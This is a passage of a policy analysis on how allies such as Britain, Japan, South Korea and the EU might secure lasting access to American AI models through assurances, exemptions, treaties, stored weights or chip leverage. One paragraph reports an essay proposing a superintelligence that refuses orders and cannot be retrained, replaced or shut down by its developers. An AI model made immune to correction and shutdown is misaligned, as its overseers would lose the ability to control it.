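Allied governments have not publicly demanded a fixed period of notice. Macron's complaints at Evian implied that he wanted notice, but he did not say how much.

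Forethought's newsletter essay on middle powers proposes the most ambitious term. Allies would insist on an American superintelligence that would refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty, whoever gave the order. For that promise to be binding, the Americans would have to be unable to retrain the system, replace it or destroy its data centres. This would in effect give an AI permanent political and military power, which the essay admits might seem insane to the Americans.

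The allies would also struggle to verify the promise. Inspecting the training run would not be enough, because they would need to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could later defeat the AI system protecting them. The essay's more modest demand is that allies get the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. The Commission asked for something close to those commercial terms in June.

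### What the allies have in common

Britain, Japan, South Korea and the EU have all sought access to American models while funding their own AI. This is the closest thing to a common allied position. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments were concluding they would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it stands to gain from that conclusion, but the conclusion fits what these governments have done.

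They also all want work for their own industries. Japan wants customers for its robots and chip materials, South Korea wants customers for its memory chips, and Britain wants data centres and investment in its start-ups.

Other terms matter mainly to one or two allies. Early testing matters most to Britain, since few other allies have an institute that could make much use of it. Canada would like an international body to do such testing. The EU has the most at stake in keeping its AI law. South Korea needs separate machines for sensitive public work and, judging by its investment deal, a cap on annual payments. Japan would need an exemption for Noetra if the project restricted large training runs. Australia has signed both Pax Silica declarations, but they are non-binding and so are weak evidence of what it would insist on.

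Washington could take advantage of these differences by offering Britain early testing, South Korea a long-term order for memory chips and Japan an exemption for Noetra, without giving any of them a lasting guarantee of access.

### Proposals to guarantee access

Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate standing assurances like those governments use for energy and weapons supplies. They propose four elements: published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if the supplier breaks its commitments. With these terms in place in June, allies would have known which capabilities might lead to a ban and would have been consulted, at least by telephone, before Anthropic received its letter. An exemption might have kept the model running for selected allied organisations. Remedies could include compensation or a right of appeal.

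They also want the packages sold under the American export programme to include enforceable guarantees of continuity and "fallback purchase rights", which would presumably let a customer buy a substitute if it lost the original service. If Washington had to restrict a model anyway, Woodward and Rogoyski would have it keep the model available to allied cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and teams that respond to attacks. Washington seems more likely to accept this narrower guarantee, because it could vet the users in advance.

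Reiners, the analyst at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that the United States should guarantee Europeans access in its own interest, because even exaggerated fears of a "kill switch" threaten its plan for an American-led alternative to Chinese AI. He notes that in 2025 the Trump administration relaxed controls on selling Nvidia chips to China because it feared strict limits would only help Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese rival. The same reasoning should apply more strongly to allies.

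American officials do not seem to have answered these proposals directly, but their conduct suggests they would object that a guarantee would limit Washington's power to respond quickly to a security threat. Lutnick kept the right to restrict Anthropic's models again, and the White House cited the security of American systems when it asked for a delay to British testing, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports.

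The objection has some force. If a model suddenly proved able to break into power grids, twelve months' notice would be absurd, and even a week might give attackers time to use the model. Washington may also learn that an approved foreign company has close links with China. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge the dilemma, since the abilities that make a model dangerous are often the ones allied defenders need.

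But the objection applies much more strongly to a fixed notice period than to the other terms. Washington could suspend a model at once, explain why within days, and restore access for approved allied bodies at the same time as for similar American ones. Under those terms, the allied bodies would have regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, four days before the controls ended. That gain would have been small, but it could be large in a cutoff that lasted a year. American agencies want similar protection for themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June 2026 presidential memorandum that tells national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

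An emergency clause would not settle who decides what counts as an emergency. If Washington decides alone, it could call a trade dispute a security threat and leave an ally with little protection when it most needed it. Leicht and Ball treat it as an open question which contracts, technical measures and institutions could guarantee lasting access.

### Which terms could an ally enforce?

An ally can enforce some of its terms by itself. It can refuse to repeal a law or keep funding an independent project, although Washington can make both difficult. Britain could require developers to submit models for testing before selling them there. Continued access is harder to enforce because the Americans would have to keep providing it for years, even when they would rather stop.

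**A political promise** is quick to make and can work as long as the people who made it want to keep it. Treasury Secretary Bessent promised Japanese banks access to Mythos, and they got it. But an ally has no legal remedy if the promise fails, as Britain found when Washington suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal. The EU's agreement to buy American AI chips has the same weakness. CEPA's *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means* points out that the agreement has no binding way to fund the purchases and doesn't guarantee that the chips will arrive.

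**A licence exemption** has legal force. If American export rules allowed sales to approved British hospitals without a licence, Anthropic could serve them without asking the Commerce Department each time. But the department could repeal the exemption. In May 2025, the Trump administration repealed the rule favouring close allies before its main obligations took effect. An exemption in an act of Congress would be safer, though it still wouldn't oblige a company to sell. It would also be of little use if the US government ran the AGI project itself, because the government could stop supplying the model.

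**A treaty** would make a broken promise more embarrassing and could require notice before either side withdrew. It would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, and Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security. The 1958 agreement that restored nuclear cooperation with Britain has one, which allows each country to share material only if it judges that doing so poses no unreasonable risk to its security. Washington also resists letting others review such judgments. In 2022 it rejected World Trade Organization rulings against steel and aluminium tariffs that it had justified on security grounds.

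**Weights on allied soil** are the best protection against a sudden cutoff, because an ally can keep running a model on its own machines without Washington's goodwill. Washington could still cut off the service if an American company operates the machines, or if the weights stay encrypted and need a key from the United States. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that contracts and product design can reduce this exposure, but that no guarantee puts American-owned AI beyond the US government's reach. An allied operator would therefore need to hold both the weights and the keys.

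An ally would also need enough hardware to run a stored model. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 linked AI chips to run Kimi K3, and an AGI might need far more. Because a stored model becomes outdated, a sensible arrangement might combine a licence exemption for access to the newest model in ordinary times with a stored copy of an older one for emergencies. Washington would find the stored copy hardest to grant because it could not take the copy back.

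**Retaliation through chip supplies** is the only one of these methods that would directly harm the United States. It would invite further retaliation, and it would work too slowly to prevent a short cutoff because American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had.

The threat would be more useful against a cutoff that lasted months, particularly if the allies put it in writing beforehand. They could agree with Washington that deliveries of memory chips or chipmaking machines would slow if access to the model stayed suspended for more than, say, 60 days. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht hopes for this kind of alliance, in which each side supplies something the other needs, but warns that it is "more contingent and up for renegotiation" than one based on shared values. An ally that enforced its access through chips would have to expect worse terms once the Americans could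 make those chips themselves.
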